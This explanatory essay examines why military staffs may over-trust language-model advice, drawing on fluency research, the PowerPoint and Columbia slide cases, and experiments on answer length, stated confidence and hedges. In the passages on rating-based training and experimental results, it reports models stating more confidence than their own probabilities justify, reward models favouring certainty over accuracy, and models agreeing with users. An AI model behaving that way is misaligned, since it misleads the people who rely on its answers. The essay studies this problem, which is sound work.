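# Fluency, confident tone and explanations as causes of over-trust in language-model advice to military staffs

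## What over-trust is and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers in ordinary language. Military staffs can use one to summarise reports, draft plans or compare options for a commander, but officers must then decide how much of the result to believe. Over-trust means believing more of it than its accuracy warrants. The main suspected causes are fluent prose, a confident tone, and attached reasons and citations, all of which appear in wrong answers as well as right ones. Most experiments on over-trust used civilians answering quiz or exam questions, so applying their results to a military headquarters is an inference.

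### A military staff and its documents

A commander of several thousand soldiers needs a staff to count the fuel, read every intelligence report and work out which roads will carry the trucks. The staff is divided into sections by broad subject. The U.S. Army's *Staff Positions* (2014) lists sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and training, logistics, civil-military operations, signal (communications) and resource management. A primary function of the staff is to help the commander make timely and accurate decisions, but it often falls short. According to the U.S. Army article *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations), observers of several recent exercises saw staffs fail to supply the information that commanders needed.

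Most of a staff's work goes into staff products, the documents that officers prepare for a commander. The most basic is the running estimate. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a field manual on how staffs work, gives a standard format for it. Each staff section keeps its own estimate and updates it continuously. It covers facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, what the enemy is doing and could do, civil considerations, conclusions and recommendations. A logistics estimate might include the fuel on hand (a fact), the belief that a certain bridge will stay open (an assumption) and the judgment that the brigade can keep attacking for three days (a conclusion). If the assumption about the bridge is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too, even if the estimate is well written.

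The staff uses the estimates to develop courses of action, which the U.S. Army's dictionary, *Operational Terms*, defines as schemes for accomplishing a mission. The staff war-games each one by playing it out against the enemy's likely moves, then compares the courses of action and recommends one.

The commander receives the recommendation in a decision briefing. The briefer first states the problem and the recommendation, then covers the facts, assumptions, options, analysis and comparison, and finally asks for a decision if the commander has not made one. The decision then goes out as an operation order, which directs subordinate commanders and coordinates their actions. Information from a running estimate may go straight into the order's annexes. The rest of the staff reads the estimate and the commander hears the briefing, but the people who act on the order may never have seen the evidence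 behind either.

The 2014 edition of the U.S. Army's FM 6-0 called for briefings that were objective and accurate, but also "forceful" in delivery, from a briefer who was "confident and relaxed". There are good reasons for this, but it means that a commander hears a confident voice whether the evidence is strong or weak. The Army has since issued new editions of FM 6-0 and its companion on planning and orders, FM 5-0, as announced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, so the quoted wording comes from an older edition.

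Language models can be used at almost any point in this chain where someone has to write. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, examined COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a commander and staff. Gallitelli saw gains in speed but warned against over-reliance on what such systems produce.

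### Trust, reliance and automation bias

People use "trust" to mean both a state of mind and a behaviour, and mixing the two up makes the research hard to follow. The review *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of someone or something else. Reliance is acting on a system's advice or adopting the system's answer. Over-reliance, in the sense that matters here, is accepting wrong advice, though the review also counts handing a task to a system that should not have it. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting correct advice.

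How much an officer trusts a model often doesn't match how much they rely on it. An officer may distrust a model but still paste its summary into the briefing because the briefing starts in twenty minutes, while another may trust it completely but have orders not to use it. A questionnaire about trust would rank the second officer above the first, even though only the first officer's use of the model affects what reaches the commander.

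Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. Researchers use it to explain over-reliance, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention it alongside two other proposed causes, complacency and cognitive offloading (leaving one's thinking to a tool).

The review groups the causes of over-trust by whether they come from the model, the system around it or the user. The model's causes are human-like language, expressions of certainty, agreement with the user, and what the review calls expert mimicry, meaning citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing. System causes include whether it offers explanations or indications of uncertainty, and whether the interface slows the user down between reading advice and accepting it. The user's causes are too little time or mental capacity to check, little inclination to think hard, and experience in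 one area that misleads in another. These user causes seem likely to affect a tired night shift in a command post. According to the review, evidence of harm in practice is still limited, partly because of poor measurement.

### Two acceptance rates

In the usual experiment, a participant (the judge) answers a question, sees the answer of an AI system (the advisor), and then gives a final answer. The simplest measure is agreement, how often the final answer matches the advice, but this also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. Other researchers therefore count how often people switch to the advice from a different first answer. For numerical answers, the measure is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves from their first answer divided by the distance from that answer to the advice. An officer who guesses 40 trucks, sees the model's estimate of 60 and settles on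 55 has moved 15 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75.

None of these shows whether moving was a good idea. For that one needs to know which advice was right, and to measure two things separately:

- acceptance of right advice, the share of correct answers that users adopt
- acceptance of wrong advice, the share of incorrect answers that users adopt

Discrimination, or how well users tell good advice from bad, is the gap between how often they accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. A feature of the text that raises both rates makes the advice more persuasive, but the advice is more informative only if the gap widens.

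One is easily mistaken for the other. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and users accept 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The developer then makes the layout more polished, and both rates rise to 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Gap between the two rates | 10 points | 0 points |
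| Right accepted plus wrong rejected | 75 | 82 |

The users now accept more answers and can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones. Before, they rejected 21 answers and caught three errors. Now they reject ten and catch one, which is what they could expect from rejecting ten answers at random.

Yet the bottom row shows more correct decisions in total with the layout, so by that measure the layout helps. Participants accepted nine more right answers and two more wrong ones. That is a good trade as long as accepting a wrong answer does less than four and a half times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The trade is fine for a quiz, but clearly not for an order that sends a column of tanks across a bridge that cannot hold them.

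The trade-off also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose only 50 of the 100 answers are right and the acceptance rates are the same as before. The feature now leads users to accept five more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so it does harm where it previously helped, even though the users and the layout are the same. Total accuracy with one model on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to a feature's effect elsewhere, which is why the two acceptance rates are worth measuring.

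The method is hard to apply to staff products. An estimate can have sound facts and a bad conclusion, and a reader may accept the facts but reject the conclusion. A course of action has no known correct answer to compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring acceptance piece by piece, comparing the draft with what the user finally submits, and running controlled studies with planted errors. Controlled studies seem to suit a headquarters best. Researchers could put a known number of false statements into a draft estimate and count how many reach the briefing.

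### Processing fluency, and why it often works

Psychologists usually explain why polished wording makes a claim more believable by processing fluency, the feeling of ease with which a person takes in a statement. People tend to read that ease as a sign of truth.

The early evidence came from studies of repetition. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) recounts a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which participants rated the truth of forty statements from 1 to 7. Later they rated another set of forty, half of them repeated from the first, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings than the new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It can persist despite a warning about the source. In 1992, Begg and colleagues told participants that one of two voices spoke only falsehoods, but the participants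 still judged that voice's statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the literature's lean towards positive results, they estimated a small but solid effect of 0.37 standard deviations. The effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate, and even when they know the relevant facts. It is less reliable for wildly implausible statements, and some studies have weakened it by asking people to judge a claim's accuracy when they first encounter it.

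Repeating a statement makes it familiar as well as easy to process, so studies of repetition cannot show whether ease alone makes people believe it. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, therefore varied ease without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that a city was in a particular country, some in colours that stood out from a white background and some in paler ones. The students judged the easily legible statements true more often. Colour has no bearing on whether such a statement is true, so the result seemed to show that ease alone can make a statement more believable.

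Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies of colour contrast and found no effect on judged truth, although people did read the high-contrast statements faster. Combining their results with earlier ones, they concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is much stronger. The polish of a language model's prose has more in common with coherence and familiar structure, which also make text easier to process, than with repetition or colour. But applying findings about coherence and structure to a well-written estimate is a guess until someone tests it directly.

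Nor is it foolish to go by fluency. Reber and Unkelbach asked when the habit is justified, and answered with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

The chance that a fluent statement is true depends on how common true statements are and on how often true and false statements are fluent. The analysis covers only statements a person has met before, and assumes that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, and P(true | fluent) equals P(true). If more than half of what people hear is true, believing fluent statements is more accurate than tossing a coin. In the analysis's example, 90 of 100 statements are true, and people judge 60% of them true regardless of the facts. They correctly accept 54 and correctly reject 4, so they are right 58% of the time.

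The cancelling means that a fluent statement is exactly as likely to be true as any other statement the person has met. People are accurate here only because most of the statements they meet are true, not because they can tell true ones from false ones. If they judged 90% of the statements true instead of 60%, the same formula would give 81 plus 1, or 82, as in the "after" column of the table above. Fluency can therefore be a reasonable guide on average without helping anyone find the bad answer.

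Fluency is a better sign of truth when false statements are seldom fluent. A reviewer of the paper proposed counting every possible statement and assuming that one in a thousand is true. In this example, a third of true statements are fluent, but only one in a thousand false statements is. A fluent statement then has about a one-in-four chance of being true, which is 250 times the chance for statements overall.

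In everyday life, true statements tend to be somewhat easier to process than false ones. One reason is repetition. The pyramid of Cheops has only one true height but many possible false ones, so the true figure gets repeated more than any single false one. Statements that fit together are also easier to take in than statements that clash, and people mostly say what they believe. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants. In the first, participants judged true statements easier to read than false ones.

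Fluency is weaker evidence of accuracy when the writer is a language model. A captain who knows nothing about bridge loads will probably write a vague or clumsy paragraph about them, which warns the colonel who reads it. A model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that fabricated content comes in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. P(fluent | false) rises towards P(fluent | true), so the reader has to rely on how often the model is right. If it is nearly always right, accepting everything it writes will nearly always work, but the reader gets no practice at noticing errors.

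Readers can unlearn the habit of taking easy-to-read statements as true, at least in a laboratory. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants were trained on statements where every easy-to-read one was false and every hard-to-read one was true. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often. Reber and Unkelbach compare them to experienced readers of murder mysteries, who know that the obvious solution is never right. It is unclear whether officers could learn something similar about model-written prose and keep applying it under time pressure. They would also need to find out when the model had been wrong, and staffs often do not.

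### How training on ratings shapes style

Models write this way partly because people preferred it. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human judgments, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r so as to predict those choices. In the common version,

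P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and the language model's training pushes it towards answers with high scores.

Accuracy affects this process only through the raters' choices. Raters should favor the accurate answer when they can check it, but otherwise they have to go by something else, and even a modest preference for confidence can then affect training. If raters who cannot tell which of two answers is right choose the more confident one 60% of the time, the formula scores that answer about 0.4 points higher. Training will make the model sound more confident wherever that raises its score, including on questions where no confidence is warranted.

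Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. Training on these preferences can also strengthen a model's tendency to agree with the user. The same mechanism would apply to length and tidy organisation, though this is an inference from how the training works. Raters have good reasons to like both, since a longer answer may cover more and headings make it easier to find things. But the reward model cannot distinguish a long answer that covers more from one that only appears to, unless the raters could.

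The review suggests that developers use reward functions that account for unwarranted certainty, and rating instructions that allow for answers that express doubt. These changes would help most on questions whose answers raters cannot check. Much of a military estimate consists of such questions, for example what the enemy will do next or whether the bridge will stay open.

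## Slide briefings as a military precedent

PowerPoint gave staff work a professional finish long before language models did. It went on sale in 1987, and within about twenty years some senior American officers were blaming it for bad decisions. Their complaint was much like the current worry about language models. It is famous, but the evidence for it is weaker than readers might expect.

### How slides replaced papers and orders

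T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, called PowerPoint "actively hostile to thoughtful decision-making" in *Dumb-dumb bullets* (2009) and argued that it had changed who was expected to make decisions. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he described the older routine, in which the staff wrote a summary of two or three pages and the decision-maker read it and had time to think before they met to discuss it. A commander who first sees the argument on a screen, at the briefer's pace, loses that time.

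Slides sometimes replaced orders too. In *Fiasco*, the journalist Thomas Ricks described how, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Lt. Gen. David McKiernan could not get his superior, Gen. Tommy Franks, to issue orders stating what to do, how and why. Franks instead passed along the slides already shown to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Holbo (2006), in *PowerPoint Corrupts the Point Absolutely*, reprinted McKiernan's complaint about getting "a bunch of PowerPoint slides" in place of an order or a plan. This is better evidence than most, because McKiernan could say exactly what was missing. But Franks may simply not have wanted to write clear orders, in which case different software would not have helped.

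The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes a set of Iraq planning slides from August 2002, now public. One of their "Key Planning Assumptions" was that the State Department would promote a credible provisional government before the invasion. According to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Prewar Slide Show Exposes Iraq Fantasy*, the planners expected as few as 5,000 American troops to remain in Iraq four years after Saddam Hussein's fall. The actual number was well over 100,000. The bullet points are hard to blame, because the slide labeled the provisional government as an assumption, and someone would have had to question the same assumption in a written paper.

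The best-known complaints come from another New York Times report, *Enemy Lurks in Briefings on Afghan War* (2010). Gen. James Mattis said that "PowerPoint makes us stupid". Brig. Gen. H. R. McMaster warned that it could create "the illusion of understanding and the illusion of control", which is close to the effect psychologists would expect from easily absorbed material. McMaster had banned slide presentations while leading the successful effort to secure the Iraqi city of Tal Afar in 2005. That shows a commander can manage without slides, but it doesn't show whether using them would have changed the outcome.

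*We have met the enemy and he is PowerPoint* (2010), the Star-Bulletin's reprint of the report, describes the slide that made the report famous, a tangled diagram of American strategy in Afghanistan. When Gen. Stanley McChrystal saw it, he joked that anyone who could make sense of it would already have won the war, and the room laughed. The slide is an odd example of the danger, because nobody there seems to have been under an illusion of understanding. A tidy slide with four bullets might have been worse because it could have created that illusion.

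### The Columbia slide

The most closely studied slide comes from NASA, not the military. In January 2003, about 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. A team of engineers estimated the damage, partly with a computer model called Crater, and presented its findings on 24 January. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

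The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the team's slides with criticism by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The slide has eleven lines, including the title, arranged in six levels. "SOFI" on the slide means the foam, and the tiles are part of the shuttle's heat shield.

| Line | Wording on the slide | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
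| 1 (title) | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | The tests suggest that the predictions err on the safe side |
| 2 | Existing foam test data "reviewed along with STS-107 Southwest Research data" | Engineers looked at the tests behind Crater and at some further data |
| 3 | "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | In tests, the model predicted more damage than occurred |
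| 4 | "Initial penetration to described by normal velocity" | Getting through the coating depends on how fast the foam hits it head-on |
| 5 | "Varies with volume/mass of projectile" | It also depends on the size of the piece |
| 6 | "Significant energy is required" for soft foam to penetrate the hard coating | It takes a hard hit to get through |
| 7 | "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | A big, fast piece can get through |
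| 8 | "Conversely, once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage" | Foam that gets through does serious harm |
| 9 | "Minor variations in total energy" can cause "significant tile damage" | Beyond that point, a slightly harder hit can do serious harm |
| 10 | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | The tests do not cover what happened to Columbia |
| 11 | "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam may have been 640 times bigger than the test pieces |

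The decisive caveat is on the last line, and the reader has to divide 1,920 by 3 to see that the piece of foam was 640 times larger than the one tested. (Later analysis put the ratio at about 400.) This caveat undercuts the title and line 3, because a model that overestimates the damage from tiny pieces of foam may not do so for a piece hundreds of times larger. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

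A hurried manager would read the title and the first few lines, learn that the model tends to overestimate damage, and take the slide as good news. The wording further down would do little to change that impression. In line 7, "it" means damage to the shuttle's protective tiles. The slide uses "significant" or "significantly" five times, and Tufte noted that the meaning ranges from barely detectable to enough damage to kill everyone. The Board found it easy to see how a senior manager could miss that the slide concerned a threat to life.

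The slide could mislead a reader through the order of its lines and its reassuring title, not through polish. Line 4 is ungrammatical, and the notation for cubic inches is inconsistent. A well-written estimate can just as easily have the same misleading order and reassuring title.

It is much less clear that the slide caused the crew's deaths. Two days before the briefing, shuttle managers had decided against seeking images of the wing. The engineers at the briefing stressed aloud that much was uncertain, including where the foam had struck and whether the Crater model was valid for a piece that size. An hour later, the mission's managers heard a short oral summary without the slides, although Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by e-mail.

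The engineers had also reached the wrong answer themselves. Crater had predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this, partly because they believed the model tended to overestimate damage, and concluded that there was no threat to the flight. The slide's title therefore reported their judgment fairly accurately. Their briefing dealt mainly with the tiles, whereas the fatal breach was in the panels along the wing's leading edge. Even a perfectly clear slide would have conveyed a mistaken analysis of mostly the wrong part of the wing, though moving line 11 to the top might still have helped if it had led somebody to ask why anyone trusted the model.

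Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* says that the Board and a second review group in 2005 both judged PowerPoint unfit for engineering reports. The Board's own comment on the slide was milder, calling NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers an illustration of poor technical communication. The Board had itself received slides from NASA officials instead of technical reports.

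### Experiments on presentation software

Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues tested how people judge the same content in different formats, which cases like these cannot show. According to Frost (2013), writing for a co-author's university, participants reviewed a scout's favourable report on a football recruit, either as typed text, as printed slides or as animated slides on a computer. The more elaborate the format, the better they expected the recruit to do, and this effect came mainly from participants who knew little about football. PolicyViz's *Research Reveals PowerPoint Is Not to Blame* (2019) quotes average ratings from what appears to be the same experiment, with 4.5 out of 7 for a printed table, 5 for a printed graph and 6 for animated graphs.

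That is a large difference for the same statistics, but every participant saw a favourable report, so the experiment measured only how persuasive each format was. Testing whether animation makes people worse at telling sound reports from misleading ones would have required a second recruit with a misleading report.

In an experiment by Park and Feigenson, mock jurors watched lawyers argue a liability case. Slides made the lawyers on either side more persuasive, and jurors rated lawyers who used them as more competent and better prepared. Because slides helped whichever side used them, their effect did not favour the right verdict. However, the jurors also remembered more details from the slides, so they may have gained some information.

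Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017), in *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?*, criticised both experiments for using only one or two presentations, made by researchers who expected slides to do better. Research on teaching was no more rigorous, but it suggests that students like slides but usually don't learn more from them. Students preferred PowerPoint in 21 of 26 studies. In 28 comparisons of their performance, PowerPoint made no difference in 17, helped in nine and hurt in two.

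Moulton and colleagues then ran a better test, randomly assigning 146 people to present without visuals, with PowerPoint, or with Prezi, a program that zooms around one large canvas. Each presenter played a retail executive urging a clothing company to accept an offer. Live audiences rated PowerPoint presentations no differently from those without visuals, and rated Prezi presentations above both.

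In a second experiment, 1,069 people watched either one of the recorded presentations or an unrelated video, then decided on the offer. The acceptance rate was 37.5% after the unrelated video, 45.5% after speech alone, 49.8% after PowerPoint and 53.7% after Prezi. The 4.3-point gap between PowerPoint and speech was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 points in favour of speech to 13 points in favour of PowerPoint. The experiment therefore makes a very large effect unlikely in this setting, but it does not show that slides are harmless. The researchers found no evidence that any format helped viewers remember or understand the case better than the others.

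The Prezi results are the most relevant to over-trust. Viewers rated Prezi presenters as more knowledgeable and more professional, although the researchers had assigned the formats at random. When the researchers tested the presenters on the business case, the three format groups did about equally well. Moulton and colleagues suggest that viewers took their enjoyment of a presentation as a sign that the presenter and the argument were good.

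None of the participants was a staff officer at work, and the clothing company's decision had no known right answer. The experiments also compared slides with speech, whereas Hammes wanted to go back to paper. They therefore did not test the central military claim that commanders make worse decisions from slides than from a short paper they have read beforehand.

### The case for slides

Slides let officers in several headquarters look at the same map at once, and a fixed template helps them find the fuel figures quickly. Franks could use one set of slides to brief Washington and inform subordinates, which is quicker than writing a separate plan. Moulton and colleagues caution against blaming or crediting the medium too much, since presentations in any format can succeed or fail.

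Slides probably made some errors in the famous cases harder to catch, but they are much less likely to have caused them. The fault lay largely with the analysis. Columbia engineers used a model far outside its range, and the assumptions in the Iraq plan were wrong before anyone put them on a slide. When the analysis is bad, a commander needs to be able to check it. Someone reading a paper can stop at the sentence about the size of the test pieces and go back to the claim it undermines, while someone watching a briefing has only as long as the briefer leaves the slide up, and the supporting detail may not be on it.

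### From slides to machine-written text

A model's draft can mislead in some of the same ways as a slide briefing. It can open with a reassuring summary and leave the decisive caveat to the end, and its finished look can suggest that the author knows the subject. The Prezi experiment used spoken business pitches, but if its result carries over to text, readers may take a well-presented estimate as evidence of knowledge that nobody on the staff has.

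The main difference between slides and language-model advice is the effort needed to make them look polished. Participants in the Moulton experiment studied the material for half an hour, then had 45 minutes to prepare a talk of less than five minutes. The Times reported that the time spent on slides had become a running joke in the Pentagon, Iraq and Afghanistan. Those hours were often wasted, but they meant that someone had handled the content, so a good set of slides was at least weak evidence of work. A language model can write polished prose in seconds, so its polish is weaker evidence that anyone has worked on the content.

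This also weakens the remedy that Hammes's essay implies. A two-page paper was valuable partly because an officer had to write it, and presumably had to think the problem through to do so. If a commander banned slides today and asked for papers instead, officers could generate them with a language model almost at once and submit them having barely read them.

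## Experiments on length, polish and stated confidence

Researchers can ask a language model to make the same answer longer, smoother or more confident, so they can change one feature of a text and leave most of the rest alone. In the experiments so far, people were more likely to believe longer and more confident answers. It is less clear what helps people spot wrong answers.

### How sure users are, and how sure the model is

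When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option. It might give option C a 46% chance, pick it because the others score lower, and then write a paragraph on why the answer is C. The reader sees the paragraph but not the probability.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered short-answer trivia questions. The trivia questions had no options to compare, so the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true and recording the probability it gave to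 "true".

The calibration gap is, loosely, how much more the users believed the answers than the model's own probabilities justified. The researchers calculated it by subtracting the model's calibration error from the users'. To find each error, they grouped the estimates by size, found the difference in each group between the average estimate and the share of answers that were right, and averaged these differences. If users gave a group of answers an average 90% chance of being right and only 60% were, that group's error is 30 points.

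The discrimination gap concerns how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Blind rating would achieve this half the time. This measure serves the same purpose as comparing the two acceptance rates, but it uses probability estimates instead of decisions to accept or reject.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
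|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error, users reading default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error, users reading matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, by model's confidence | 75.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| The same, by users reading default explanations | 58.9% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
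| The same, by users reading matched wording | 69.4% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

(The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, described below.)

With the models' default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' own probabilities were a fairly good guide to which were right. In the trivia column, the calibration gap is only 2.4 points, so users were nearly as well calibrated as the model, but the discrimination gap is the largest of the three. A staff could therefore know roughly how often its model is right and still have little idea which paragraph of an estimate is wrong.

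The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Users may have been overconfident partly because they expected a model to do as well as it usually does. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Such a gap cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, whose users had the largest calibration error, because PaLM 2 scored about the same on the full set of exam questions as on the selected ones.

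Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might sound more confident than its own probabilities justify. One is training on human ratings. The other is that the model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and produces whatever text best fits that answer. If the answer is C, that text tends to be an argument for C, whether the model gave C a 46% or a 96% probability.

### Longer answers

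In the second experiment, another 179 people judged answers in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). A typical long version from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two.

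Only the comparison between the long and short versions is a fair test of length, because the nine-word version also lacks reasons. Even there, the longer text adds content as well as words. It may restate a law of physics or rule out the other options, which a reader who knew the subject could check. Most participants did not know the subject, which seems to be why Steyvers and colleagues think they relied on length. An intelligence officer might do better when reading about an enemy brigade, but would probably be in much the same position as the participants when reading about bridge loads.

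### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Stated confidence strongly affected people's ratings. For all three models, they rated "sure" answers highest, "somewhat sure" answers lower and "not sure" answers lowest. People therefore do take a model's expressed doubt into account, and the obvious next step is to have the model express doubt when the probability it assigns to its answer is low.

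Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence by filtering their existing data. For GPT-3.5, they kept only users' responses to "not sure" wording where the model's confidence was 65% or less, to "somewhat sure" wording where it was above 65% and up to 75%, and to "sure" wording where it was above 75%. Matching reduced users' calibration error for every model and closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap (see the "matched wording" rows in the table).

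The simulation slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, users put the right answer first 65% of the time instead of 69%, which is still better than 59% with default explanations. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less confident, and the results showed the same pattern. This experiment came closer to changing tone alone, since the argument stayed roughly the same.

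Matching did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, participants chose an option after seeing the model's choice, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A person who rightly doubts an answer but knows nothing about the subject can only guess at another.

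A headquarters should be able to do better than the participants, because an officer who doubts a figure for the bridge can call the engineers, which the participants could not do. But the doubt is only useful if somebody has time to follow it up.

In this experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were unsure and to explain why, and the models did so even when the answer was right. In one question, a cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, so the two must then have the same velocity. In the unsure version, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. A model can produce a plausible reason for doubt as easily as one for confidence, so officers should not treat a thoughtful-sounding caveat as proof that it reflects uncertainty in the model's calculations.

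### Polished answers with errors in them

*Style Over Substance* (2023) bears on whether good writing can outweigh a factual mistake. Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write answers of roughly 100 words. Some were correct, and for others the researchers told GPT-4 to include one minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number. Raters preferred well-written answers with factual errors to answers whose main fault was being too short or ungrammatical.

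The raters may have seen the factual errors and cared more about the grammar, or they may have missed the errors. The second seems more likely for many of the answers, since a wrong number in an otherwise sound paragraph is hard to spot without looking it up, whereas anyone can see a grammatical mistake. Either way, the raters penalized grammatical mistakes more than factual errors. A staff officer who compares a clumsy paragraph from the engineers with a smooth one from a model may well do the same.

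That step is a guess, however, because people don't always act on the answer they prefer, and an officer who knows who wrote a clumsy paragraph has reasons besides its style to believe it. The answers also differed in content as well as polish, since a very short answer leaves things out. A cleaner test would give officers either a rough or a polished version of the same draft estimate, with the same planted errors.

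### Hedges on medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Unlike participants in the experiments on matched wording, they could look things up in any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right.

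The first of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges changed both figures in the same direction, but not significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. They did differ in willingness to use the system again, which was 2.91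 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. This may tempt a developer to leave out first-person hedges.

The researchers also split the results by whether the system was right, an analysis they call exploratory, meaning that they had not committed to it in advance. Because each question had only two possible answers, the figures convert directly into the two acceptance rates.

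| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |
| Group with no AI (reached the same answer unaided) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

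A hedge placed at random contains no information about whether the answer is right, yet people seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw one. The hedges probably prompted them to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, and several wrote that they had searched because the system seemed unsure. This group also accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with no hedges, even when the answer itself was unhedged, so a few hedges may have made people warier in general.

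Whether hedging helps depends on how often the model is wrong. With a first-person hedge, acceptance of right advice fell by 3 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by about 8. If those figures held for a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right, hedging every answer would lose almost three correct acceptances and prevent less than one wrong one. Judged by accuracy alone, hedging unrelated to whether an answer is right helps only when the model is right less than about three-quarters of the time. It could still help with a more accurate model if an error does far more harm than a needless check. Otherwise, a more accurate model needs hedges that appear mainly on its wrong answers.

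The group with no AI got the most answers right (74.2%) and finished fastest, which shows that hedges only partly offset the harm done by the AI's wrong answers. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the result is not evidence against using a good model.

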